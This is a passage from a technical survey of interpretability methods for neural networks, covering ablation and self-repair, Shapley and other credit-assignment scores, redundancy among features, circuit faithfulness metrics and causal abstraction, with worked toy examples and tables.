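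Mueller recommends ablating features when they are on and also switching them on when they are off. In the toy network, the second test finds both a and b. But both tests can miss the same feature. Suppose a network adds 4 to the logit when at least two of three features are on. Removing any one feature when all three are on doesn't change the logit, and neither does adding any one when all three are off. Only tests that change two features together would show that the features matter.

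It is unclear how common such cases are. Mueller notes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. He adds that when several components push towards the same result, their effects usually add up. Backup components, by contrast, were already well documented.

### Networks that compensate for damage

In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small picks a name. When they ablated the heads that normally write the name into the answer, backup heads took over part of the job. A year later, *The Hydra Effect* described the same behaviour between whole layers. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages backups by switching off random parts of a network during training. The study also found that late MLP layers tend to lower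 the score of the model's most likely answer.

To measure this self-repair, researchers compare the total change in the answer's logit with the change in what the ablated head contributed directly:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If ablation removes a direct contribution of 3 and the logit falls by only 1, the self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) applied this measure to every attention head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the repair was incomplete, so ablating them still had a small effect. Even heads in the last layer showed some self-repair, although no attention or MLP layer comes after them. Part of the repair must therefore come from something simpler than a backup component, such as the final step that rescales the activations.

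More recent work has tried to find backups systematically. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, start with a set P of components known to matter and look for components whose effect grows once P is gone:

growth of c = [E(P and c) − E(P)] − E(c)

This is the interaction between c and P. In the toy network with P = {a}, ablating b has an effect of 0 before a is removed and 4 afterward, so b's growth is 4. In GPT-2's name task, adding the heads with the highest growth to an incomplete circuit reduced a measure of its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. In all eight other models that Gong and colleagues tested, the heads they found completed circuits better than matched random heads did.

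*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that compensation is a fixed property of the intact network, not a backup that activates in response to damage. For example, suppose a head adds h to the logit and a later component always adds −0.7h. With h = 3, their net contribution is 0.9. Setting h to zero removes both parts, so the logit falls by only 0.9, although the head's direct contribution was 3. The formula above gives a self-repair of 2.1, but no new component has become active. Zero, mean and resample ablation set h to different values, or "doses", so they produce different amounts of compensation from the same later component.

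If this account is right, a low ablation score for the head correctly measures its net effect, but not its own contribution. According to the same paper, the usual way of measuring direct effects is less reliable further from the output, which is why all known compensators are in late layers.

### Three ways to divide the credit

Let v(S) be the readout when the features in S are intact and all others are ablated, and let N be the full set of n features. The simplest scores compare two of these values. Leaving one feature out gives

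v(N) − v(N without i)

and adding one feature alone gives

v(i alone) − v(none)

Both need only n + 1 runs per input to score every feature. They correspond to the corrupting and restoring tests of activation patching.

The Shapley value, which averages over every order of adding features, can score hidden features too:

φᵢ = Σ_(S without i) [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S and i) − v(S)]

In the toy network on input 1, a adds 4 if it comes before b and nothing if it comes after. It comes before b in half of the orders, so it scores 2, and b scores 2 by the same reasoning. Feature c is off, so it scores 0.

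| Score of feature a | 4·max(a, b) − 1 | 4ab − 1 | 4 if at least two of three are on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Add one alone | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |

Shapley values are attractive mainly because they add up to the total change in the readout. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains that the Shapley value is the only rule that does this and also gives interchangeable features equal scores, gives zero to features that never make a difference, and scores each feature on the sum of two readouts by adding its scores on each.

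A Shapley value doesn't show why a feature matters. Features a and b each score 2 whether the network takes their maximum or their product. We could safely delete either one if the network takes the maximum, but deleting either would ruin the prediction if it takes the product. To learn which features can be deleted, a researcher still needs the leave-one-out scores or the interactions.

An exact calculation needs 2ⁿ runs for each input, which is easy for very small sets. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides the effect of one attention head among its query, key and value vectors. That requires only eight combinations, with each vector taken from either a clean prompt or a corrupted one. But the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

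Researchers therefore estimate the scores, either by sampling random feature orders or by using KernelSHAP, which runs the model on a sample of feature sets and fits a weighted regression with one coefficient per feature. KernelSHAP samples mostly very small and very large sets, where the effect of a single feature is easiest to see.

Another shortcut ignores interactions among three or more features. The Shapley value then becomes

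φᵢ ≈ v(i alone) − v(none) + ½ Σⱼ Iᵢⱼ

where Iᵢⱼ is the extra rise from restoring i and j together, beyond the sum of their separate rises. For the maximum this gives 4 + ½(−4) = 2, which is exact. For the network that needs two of three features, it gives 4 for each feature, three times the correct value, because the three-way interaction is large. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a pairwise approximation to score all 704 heads of the language model TinyLlama on school mathematics problems, and finds the most important ones in the middle layers. Scoring every pair of 704 heads already involves 247,456 pairs.

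Shapley values also depend on how a network's activations are divided into features. If an SAE splits one latent into 100 interchangeable copies, each copy gets one hundredth of the original score, even though the network hasn't changed. Single-feature scores may have a similar problem. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) compared SAEs of increasing size on Gemma 2 2B and found that the number of latents with effects above a fixed threshold fell at one size before rising again. They suggest that some causal directions had split across two latents, each with an effect below the threshold, but they haven't tested this directly.

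### When features are copies of each other

Statisticians met the same difficulty with correlated measurements long before anyone applied it to hidden features. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, compare several solutions. Let μ be the best prediction of an outcome Y from all the features X. One common score removes feature j, finds the best prediction μ₋ⱼ from the others, and measures how much the error grows:

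E[(μ₋ⱼ − Y)² − (μ − Y)²]

Another score keeps the original prediction rule but replaces feature j with a random value typical of cases where the other features have their present values. Du and colleagues show that, with squared errors, half of this score equals the first score. That shared value is the average variance of μ that remains once we know every feature except j, so both are called conditional importance scores.

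When two features are exact copies, each has a conditional importance of zero because the other determines it. Suppose Y is x₁ + x₂ plus noise, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal and have mean 0 and variance 1. Together they explain 4 units of Y's variance, which we can divide between them in several ways.

| Rule | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional importance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
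| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Disentangled feature importance | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The last rule is Du and colleagues' own proposal. They transform the features into independent coordinates, calculate the importance of each coordinate, and pass it back to the original features:

credit for feature l = Σⱼ (importance of coordinate j) × (sensitivity of l to j)²

More exactly, they average this product over the data. Both copies vary fully with the one coordinate that matters, so both get full credit. The scores depend on the chosen transformation, and a high score doesn't mean the network needs the feature.

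As with feature c in the toy data, a conditional importance of zero doesn't mean that a network ignores x₁.

Another option is to give all the shared credit to the strongest feature. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) does this to find concepts that a medical image classifier may be using as shortcuts, such as a patient's sex. The method divides the variance of a layer's activations among a list of labelled concepts and the outcome, and reports how much is left over. In one test, a skin-cancer classifier that had never seen a certain microscope artefact in training was given images where the artefact was increasingly correlated with melanoma. A probe gave the artefact up to 12% of the total importance, while the method gave it less than 1% in the last two layers. The method therefore protects well against false alarms. But it doesn't intervene on the activations,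 so if two concepts nearly coincide, it could give all the credit to the one the network ignores.

Which rule to use depends on the researcher's goal. Someone who wants a smaller network should treat copies as expendable, remove one, and measure the rest again. Someone who wants to erase dangerous knowledge from a model has to find every copy, so a rule that gives copies no credit would be the worst choice. For a report on how much each part contributed to one decision, it helps if the shares add up to the total, as Shapley values do.

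### Searching for a set of features

A researcher who wants a small set of features that is enough to produce the prediction may not need a score for every feature. Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise. The researcher picks the feature with the largest effect, then repeatedly adds the feature that most increases the effect of the set. Choosing 10 of GPT-2's 144 heads this way takes 1,395 tests on each input. Greedy search can miss both kinds of interaction, though. If we start with everything ablated and restore features one by one, the search picks a in the toy network and leaves out the backup, b, because b adds nothing once a is restored. If the network multiplies a and b, restoring either one alone has no effect, so the search has no basis for picking either.

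Another approach is to give each feature a mask between 0 (ablated) and 1 (intact) and learn all the masks together by gradient descent, with a penalty for each feature kept. Arora and colleagues compared mask learning with gradient scores on attention heads and MLP blocks, measuring how much of the full model's logit difference survived. On an addition task, multiplying each activation by its gradient scored only 0.14, while two mask-learning methods scored 1.30 and 1.40. But integrated gradients, which scores each component separately, reached 1.20. Most of the gap on this task therefore seems to come from the inaccuracy of a single gradient rather than from scoring components one at a time.

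If a mask preserves the output, we know only that we can remove that particular set of features together. Suppose two features add 5 and −5 to the logit. We can ablate both without changing the output, but ablating either one alone changes it a lot, so it would be wrong to call them unimportant.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) impose the stricter condition that the unneeded parts must be removable in any combination. Under this condition, the two cancelling features both count as important. In the toy network on input 1, at least one of a and b must count as important because the network can't lose both, but the condition doesn't determine which.

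They apply this condition to pieces of a network's weights. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices, and train a second network to predict how important each piece c is for each token, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. Then they weaken the pieces by random amounts:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ, with g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

A piece with g_c = 1 stays intact, while a piece with g_c = 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Training reduces the KL divergence between the outputs with W and W′ while keeping the importance values as low as possible. Since nobody can test every combination, Bushnaq and colleagues use both random masks and masks optimised to do as much damage as possible.

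For a language model with 67 million parameters, they obtained about 10,000 usable pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 for each token. Random masks raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.84. Masks optimised to do damage were much more disruptive, with divergence from the original output reaching 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 25.3 after 160. Masking some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore still wrecks the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness to such masks is necessarily desirable.

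### What joint ablations have found

Single neurons in a large model may have effects too small to measure. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, studied a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and 250,880 MLP neurons. Mishra defined a neuron's effect as the rise in the model's loss on its own written reasoning. The median absolute effect was 0.000024. An edit no larger than a rounding error changed the loss by about 0.0001, about four times as much.

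To see whether the scores were reproducible, Mishra calculated them on two separate halves of the data and compared the rankings.

| Neurons ablated together | Rank correlation between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

The correlation stayed over 0.8 above 100 neurons. Mishra also took 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared the effect of ablating each group at once with the sum of its neurons' single effects. The sum was negative for every group, which implied that removing the neurons would improve the model. But the joint effect was positive in 45 of the 50 groups, and was typically about a tenth as large as the sum in magnitude.

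Mishra concludes that the neurons' effects cancel, but cancellation alone can't explain why the sum of the single effects differs from the joint effect. If positive and negative effects just added up, the two would match. Either the neurons interact or the single measurements are biased. Bias is a serious possibility, because an error of −0.00001 in each of 100 measurements would add up to −0.001. Mishra's gradient estimates for single neurons also failed validation against true ablations. The experiment is strong evidence against trusting such small scores, but weaker evidence about how the neurons work together.

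Larger components were easier to measure, but the results still depended on the target. Mishra ranked attention heads by how much ablating each one raised the loss, then removed the lowest-ranked heads. In two models with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy was 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower when heads were ranked by the loss on the final answer than when they were ranked by the loss on the reasoning. These models have usually stated the answer in their reasoning before they give it as the final answer, so ablating a single head usually has little effect on whether they can repeat it. In one model, a single head received 97% of the total score, which left the order of the others almost arbitrary. Results for two larger models were too noisy to be conclusive.

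Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, tested pairs and triples of SAE latents in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. The latents in each triple came from three different layers and mostly concerned the same biological process, such as cell division. The target was the activity of latents in a later layer. With d as the average change divided by the standard deviation, the score for a triple was

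R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

The average was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples from the same process. The joint effect was smaller than the sum of the individual effects in 94.1% of 5,000 cases and larger in seven.

Kendiukhov interprets this as massive redundancy and as evidence that the model has no logic requiring several features at once. But in an ablation experiment, such logic would produce a ratio below 1. The network 4ab − 1 has a ratio of 4/8, or 0.5, while a network with a backup has a ratio above 1. A low ratio could also occur because ablating a latent in an early layer already suppresses the latent in a later one. Opposite effects lower the ratio too, because the formula ignores their signs. If two latents have effects of 3 and −1 that add up exactly, the ratio is 2/4. The experiment shows that adding up single scores would overstate the joint effect, and suggests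 that backups are rare among these latents. It covered only eight triples in one model, so it is weak evidence about networks in general.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) gives a clearer case of redundancy. Oskin trained a language model in which some units compute simple logical combinations, such as "A and not B". Removing these units from one layer at a time raised the loss by amounts that added up to about 3.5, but removing them from all layers together raised it by 5.16. Removing the same number of ordinary units from every layer raised it by 4.63, so most of the damage was not specific to the logical units.

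One of these units separated function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating it changed the loss by less than 0.001. Oskin then removed the whole direction for this distinction from the layer's output, which affected every unit that contributed to it. This did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same length. Removing a direction can therefore score units jointly with only one ablation, provided the researcher knows which direction to remove.

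Ablating many features together isn't always a good test of redundancy. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined latents that respond to particular names in GPT-2 as it chose the right name to complete a prompt. Ablating one latent lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average when its name was the answer, and had essentially no effect otherwise. Ablating fifteen together still left the model correct on 98% of prompts, which the paper cites as evidence of redundant pathways. But each latent responds mainly to its own name, so most of the fifteen were probably inactive on any one prompt. The joint test also used accuracy rather than logit difference, and a fall of 0.67 will rarely change the answer when the logit difference in this task is typically about 3.5.

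### When single scores are enough

Effects do sometimes add up almost exactly. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, trained SAEs on sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then steered two small language models with the latent that best matched each concept. They measured the change in a concept's log-odds, as estimated by a probe on the final layer. For pairs of latents, the sum of the changes from steering with each one alone predicted the change from steering with both, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00.

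Although the latents didn't interact, steering with one often changed several concepts. Mueller and colleagues divided the change in the intended concept by the total change in the others. For one type of SAE in Pythia 70M, this ratio averaged 0.29, so the unintended changes typically added up to more than three times the intended one. A researcher could have predicted the combined effect of two latents from their individual scores, but only by measuring each latent's effect on every concept. Latents might also interact under ablation, because steering doesn't test whether one latent can replace another.

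Scoring features one at a time is also enough to support some claims, whether or not their effects are additive. If ablating one feature clearly changes the output, the output depends on that feature under the conditions of the test. A score near zero is harder to interpret, because the feature may be irrelevant, the network may compensate for its removal, or it may be one of many features that each contribute a little.

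Joint tests also have drawbacks. An SAE with 24,576 latents has about 302 million pairs of latents, and the number of possible sets doubles with each added latent. Ablating more features also tends to push activations further from their normal range. Halfway through a random Shapley ordering, for example, half of the features are ablated.

A researcher can check a shortlist of features for interactions with one extra run per input, by ablating the whole shortlist together and comparing the result with the sum of the single scores. A large difference means that the features interact. Close agreement suggests that they don't, but a redundant pair and a synergistic pair can offset each other. Splitting the shortlist into random halves and repeating the comparison on each half would reveal many such cases.

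## Testing a whole circuit against the full model

Ablating a shortlist of features together shows how much the network loses without them. Researchers who propose a circuit make a larger claim, that a small part of the network can carry out some behaviour more or less by itself. To test this, they usually ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour remains.

### From scores to a circuit

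Most automatic methods follow the same steps.

1. Choose a task and write pairs of clean and corrupted prompts.
2. Score every component, or every connection between two components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to connections, and EAP-IG uses integrated gradients instead.
3. Keep the highest-scoring parts, up to a chosen size.
4. Run the model on new clean prompts, but replace every signal from outside the circuit with its corrupted value. The kept components compute as usual from whatever inputs they now receive.
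5. Compare the readout with that of the full model.

Some methods combine the second and third steps. ACDC ablates each connection in turn and discards it if the output barely changes, while Edge-SP learns a mask over all the connections.

The result of the comparison is the circuit's faithfulness:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the readout, usually a logit difference, N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the full network, 2.5 for the circuit and 1.5 with everything ablated. Then

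f = (2.5 − 1.5) / (3.5 − 1.5) = 0.5

Dividing 2.5 by 3.5 would give 0.71, but this would credit the circuit with a preference the network has even when the whole circuit is removed.

A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on the readout, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated network. The score can fall outside this range. If m(N) and m(∅) are almost equal, a tiny change in m(C) changes the score enormously. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe software that marks such scores as invalid. The software also compares each circuit with random ones of the same size, since a large random part of a network may also preserve some of the behaviour.

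### Sufficient and necessary

A high f shows that a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour under the chosen ablation. It doesn't show that the circuit is necessary, meaning that the behaviour disappears without it. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measure necessity by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest alone, and call the result "kill":

kill(C) = (m(N) − m(N without C)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

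For the toy network, input 1 is the clean input, and the corrupted input has every feature off. The logit is 3 for the full network and −1 with everything ablated. Since a and b can substitute for each other, a circuit containing only feature a has f = 1 but a kill of 0. If the network multiplied a and b, the same circuit would have f = 0 and a kill of 1. The circuit containing both features scores 1 on both measures in either network.

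*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that an experimenter can test each property by starting from either the clean or the corrupted run. The last column gives the results for the circuit that contains only *a*.

| Starting run | Change | Property tested | Logit if the circuit passes | Logit for circuit {a} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
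| Clean | Corrupt everything else | Sufficiency | 3 | 3 |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | Sufficiency | 3 | 3 |
| Clean | Corrupt the circuit | Necessity | −1 | 3 |
| Corrupted | Restore everything else | Necessity | −1 | 3 |

In a deep network, the two sufficiency tests can disagree, because restoring a component also restores the effects of earlier components outside the circuit.

A few parts of a circuit can be necessary for a behavior even when many more are needed to produce it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits for animacy that were often large and spread out, but corrupting just the 20 highest-ranked connections lowered faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models tested. Because breaking one necessary part can make a whole circuit fail, a large drop in faithfulness doesn't show that researchers have found every part.

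Removing a circuit can also destroy a behaviour by damaging parts that the model needs for many tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. In the language model Qwen3-1.7B, one version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill in four of five tasks. But after the subtraction, its score was negative in three tasks because removing the heads it selected hurt the other tasks more, on average, than the target task.

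### Helping the model or matching it

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), reports that researchers have used faithfulness for two aims. One is to find the parts that improve performance on a task. The other is to find every part that has a strong effect, including parts that make performance worse. Some studies have searched for circuits with one aim and scored them by the other.

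The benchmark gives each aim its own measure. Let Cₖ be the circuit that a method proposes when it may keep a share k of the network's connections. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

A higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is 0. In practice, Mueller and colleagues calculate f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and join the points with straight lines.

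The measures can give different results. Suppose a network has three components of equal size that add 3, −2 and 1 to the logit difference. The logit difference is 2 for the full network and 0 when everything is ablated. One method ranks the components by how much they increase the logit difference, and another ranks them by the absolute size of their effect.

| Order in which components are added | f with one | f with two | f with three | CPR | CMD |
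|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, −2 (most helpful first) | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 3, −2, 1 (largest effect first) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The first ranking scores better on CPR, and the second scores better on CMD. The two-component circuit from the first ranking leaves out the harmful component and has twice the full network's logit difference (f = 2). That is a success if we want to know which parts support the right answer, but an error if we want to explain what the network does, because the circuit is much more confident than the network. CMD penalises f = 2 exactly as much as f = 0.

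Overshooting has a large effect on real comparisons between methods. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method with Arora and colleagues' method for ranking components, described earlier, on twelve combinations of model and task from the benchmark. Arora and colleagues' method, which was trained to produce a large logit difference, had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot. But its values of 1 − CMD added up to 1.0 over the twelve combinations, compared with 9.1 for Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method.

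CPR and CMD also give little weight to small circuits, although researchers usually want a small one. Circuits with more than 50% of the connections get half the weight in each integral, and those with less than 10% get only a tenth. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose averaging over sizes on a logarithmic scale and counting any f above 1 as 1.

Two rankings for a grammar task show the difference. The first recovered much of the behaviour with very small circuits. The second recovered nothing until it included about 1% of the network, and then overshot the full model. The second did better on CPR (1.01 to 0.94) and very slightly better on CMD, while the first did better on the logarithmic measure (0.76 to 0.59). However, capping f at 1 prevents the measure from detecting that a circuit has left out the harmful parts.

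### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit they found in GPT-2 small for choosing the right name recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components gave much higher scores, and the median was well above 100% in the version that best represented Wang and colleagues' hypothesis.

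The order of averaging also mattered. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Both average 2.5, so averaging before dividing gives a recovery of 100%. Dividing first gives 50% for the first prompt and 300% for the second, which average to 175%. A score near 100% for a whole data set can therefore hide large errors in both directions. In Miller and colleagues' data, a few individual prompts gave scores of tens of thousands of percent.

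They argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their example is a tiny transformer built from a known program, which outputs the share of the letters so far that are "x". One connection supplies the position of each letter. Resampling from another text leaves the positions unchanged, so the circuit doesn't need to include this connection. It does need to include the connection under zero ablation, which erases the positions. Three discovery methods made mistakes when scored against the circuit defined by zero ablation, but perfectly recovered the one defined by resampling.

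The result also depends on whether the experimenter keeps whole components or only particular connections. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia models continue a repeated sequence, predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". When they kept only the connections that appeared in circuits from all five of their sets of prompts, the largest model's accuracy was 0.12. It was 0.85 higher when they also kept every other outgoing connection from the same components. In the smallest model, the difference was 0.22.

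Keeping fewer connections lowered the score here, but it raised the score of Wang and colleagues' circuit. One likely reason is that the two scores use different readouts. Cutting a connection can remove a harmful influence as well as a helpful one, and a logit difference can keep rising past the full model's value, while accuracy can't go above 100%.

Mueller and colleagues compare the sizes of the two kinds of circuit by counting a component as all of its outgoing connections. If a circuit includes only some of a component's neurons, each connection counts in proportion to the share included. Circuits made of whole components tend to do poorly on the benchmark because each component takes up a large part of the size limit.

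### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A faithfulness score may be sensitive to such choices and still rank circuits correctly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a circuit can score higher on faithfulness than another of the same size that reproduces the model's behaviour better.

The experiments used four tasks that earlier researchers had studied in pretrained language models: choosing a name, completing a year that must be later than another, completing Python documentation, and forming acronyms. They also used ten small models built to contain a known circuit. Each circuit received two scores.

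- F was the average KL divergence from the full model's output on 100 prompts, with the sign reversed so that higher is better.
- Q was the share of answers on 100 other prompts that matched the full model's answers, including its mistakes. (On the year task, any later year counted as correct.)

To calculate Q, they always replaced signals outside the circuit with values from other prompts. For F, they tried replacing them with resampled values, means and zeros. They called a pair of circuits misranked if one had the higher F and the other had the higher Q.

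The circuits in the first experiment came from swapping parts of a reference circuit for parts outside it, not from a discovery method. With resampling, F misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the four language-model tasks. Calculating F with zeros instead raised the rate on the year task from 4.4% to 53.4%, slightly worse than choosing between the circuits by coin toss. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher F gave about 26 percentage points fewer correct answers on average. Mean ablation raised the year-task rate only to 6.2%.

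Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared circuits that the same method had found.

| Discovery method | Misranked with resampling | Misranked with means | Misranked with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

These figures are for the four language-model tasks. Using another readout for F didn't help. With resampling and all four methods combined, the rate was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for probability difference.

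They explain that ablation changes the conditions in which the kept parts operate. Suppose a kept component outputs ReLU(u + v − 2), where u comes from inside the circuit and v comes from outside and is always 2. In the full model, the component outputs u whenever u is positive. Resampling and mean ablation leave v at 2, but setting v to zero makes the component output zero unless u is above 2. If v varies between prompts, resampling can also give v the wrong value.

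To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored the full model's normal signals on some of the connections outside the circuits and recalculated F. They tried up to 50 random selections, and counted a success only if a selection that corrected the ranking on the first set of prompts also corrected it on the second. This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of connections, typically the inputs to a single component.

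This is good evidence that the ranking depends on signals from outside the circuit. The repair may not be specific to incorrect rankings, though, since 50 attempts might also reverse many correct ones. Trying the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often that happens. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a restored signal may give the circuit information it couldn't have computed itself.

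### Is the held-out score a better judge?

Measuring Q also involves ablating the rest of the network, so the altered conditions that may distort F can also distort Q. When F uses zero ablation, a misranking shows that two kinds of ablation rank the circuits differently. If Geng and colleagues had used zero ablation for Q, some of the circuits they call worse might have come out better.

When both scores use resampling, they still measure different things. Suppose the full model gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The first circuit has a KL divergence of 0.0008 but its top answer differs from the model's, while the second has a divergence of 0.80 and the same top answer as the model. The first circuit therefore does better on F, and the second does better on Q. F is the right score for someone who wants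 to explain the model's probabilities.

Many of the differences were also small. With resampling, the discovery methods' circuits that F wrongly ranked higher were worse by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. Q used 100 prompts, so one point corresponds to a single prompt, and Geng and colleagues counted misrankings of any size. The results with zeros are harder to dismiss, because the median difference on the language-model tasks in the first experiment was 14 points, compared with 1 point with resampling.

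In support of Q, they report that nearly all the known circuits scored above 97%, and that scores generally fell as they replaced more of a reference circuit. On the name task, average Q fell from 99% with one connection replaced to 48% with three quarters replaced. Q can therefore detect serious damage. But in nine of the ten models with a known circuit, the circuits that EAP-IG found had a higher average Q than the known circuit, so a higher Q can't mean a closer match to the mechanism in those cases.

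Geng and colleagues accept that Q tests behaviour and can't identify the mechanism. Their results are a strong reason not to choose between circuits by zero ablation alone. The 13.2% to 24.4% rates measure how often two reasonable tests disagree, but not how often selecting by faithfulness leads to the wrong mechanism.

### Different prompts, different circuits

The circuit researchers find for a task also depends on the prompts they use. Makou and colleagues used ACDC to find 75 circuits for copying sequences in five Pythia models. Some prompts contained only common words and others only rarer ones, and the team drew three independent samples of each kind. Circuits for different kinds of words shared many connections but were far from identical.

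The differences between circuits had little to do with the kind of words used, since two circuits for the same kind overlapped only slightly more than two for different kinds. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for the same kind of words, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the other samples. Connections found with only one kind of words helped the model almost as much on the other kinds. Removing any of the 75 circuits left accuracy at or very near zero, so a circuit can pass a test of necessity without being unique.

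To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue in the prompt. In six models where direct ablations showed that the rules used different components, the circuits for the two rules differed in both function and connections.

Changing the form of a task has larger effects than changing its words. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In one task, the model reads a list of objects in boxes and has to say what one box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness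 of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Overlap between circuits poorly predicted whether they were interchangeable. The median overlap, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit, was 0.54 for pairs in which each circuit worked on the other's prompts, 0.55 for pairs in which only one did, and 0.45 for pairs in which neither did. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts is more informative than comparing their connections.

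A single faithful circuit can also contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found from addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found from boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit and 28% in both. The mixed circuit seems to have combined two mechanisms, which could not be detected from its faithfulness scores.

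## Using the prediction of a hypothesised algorithm as the target

A circuit's faithfulness measures how much of a behaviour one part of a network can reproduce, but not what that part computes. To test a claim about what it computes, researchers write down an algorithm that the network might be following, make corresponding changes inside the algorithm and the network, and compare their outputs. The target is the algorithm's output after the change, which may differ from both the true label and the network's original output.

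*Faithful, Interpretable Model Explanations via Causal Abstraction*, a 2022 post from the Stanford AI Lab, uses the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third, but it could instead start with the last two. Both procedures give 9 for the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 15 for the inputs 4, 5, 6, so these outputs don't show which one the network uses. If we keep the inputs 1, 3, 5 but replace the intermediate sum with its value for 4, 5, 6, the first procedure gives 9 + 5 = 14 and the second gives 1 + 11 = 12.

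### Matching an algorithm to a network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe this kind of test with four terms.

- A high-level causal model is the hypothesised algorithm, written as a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones.
- An alignment pairs each of the algorithm's variables with a hidden feature, and specifies which values of the feature stand for which values of the variable.
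- An interchange intervention is activation patching from one input, the source, into another, the base, in which the researcher also makes the matching change in the algorithm.
- Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs of inputs for which the two altered answers agree.

With N for the network, A for the algorithm, and h for the feature aligned with variable V, a base b and a source s count as a success if

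N(b | do(h = h(s))) = A(b | do(V = V(s)))

If the network and the algorithm agree under every intervention that the alignment covers, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

### Transplanting a carry

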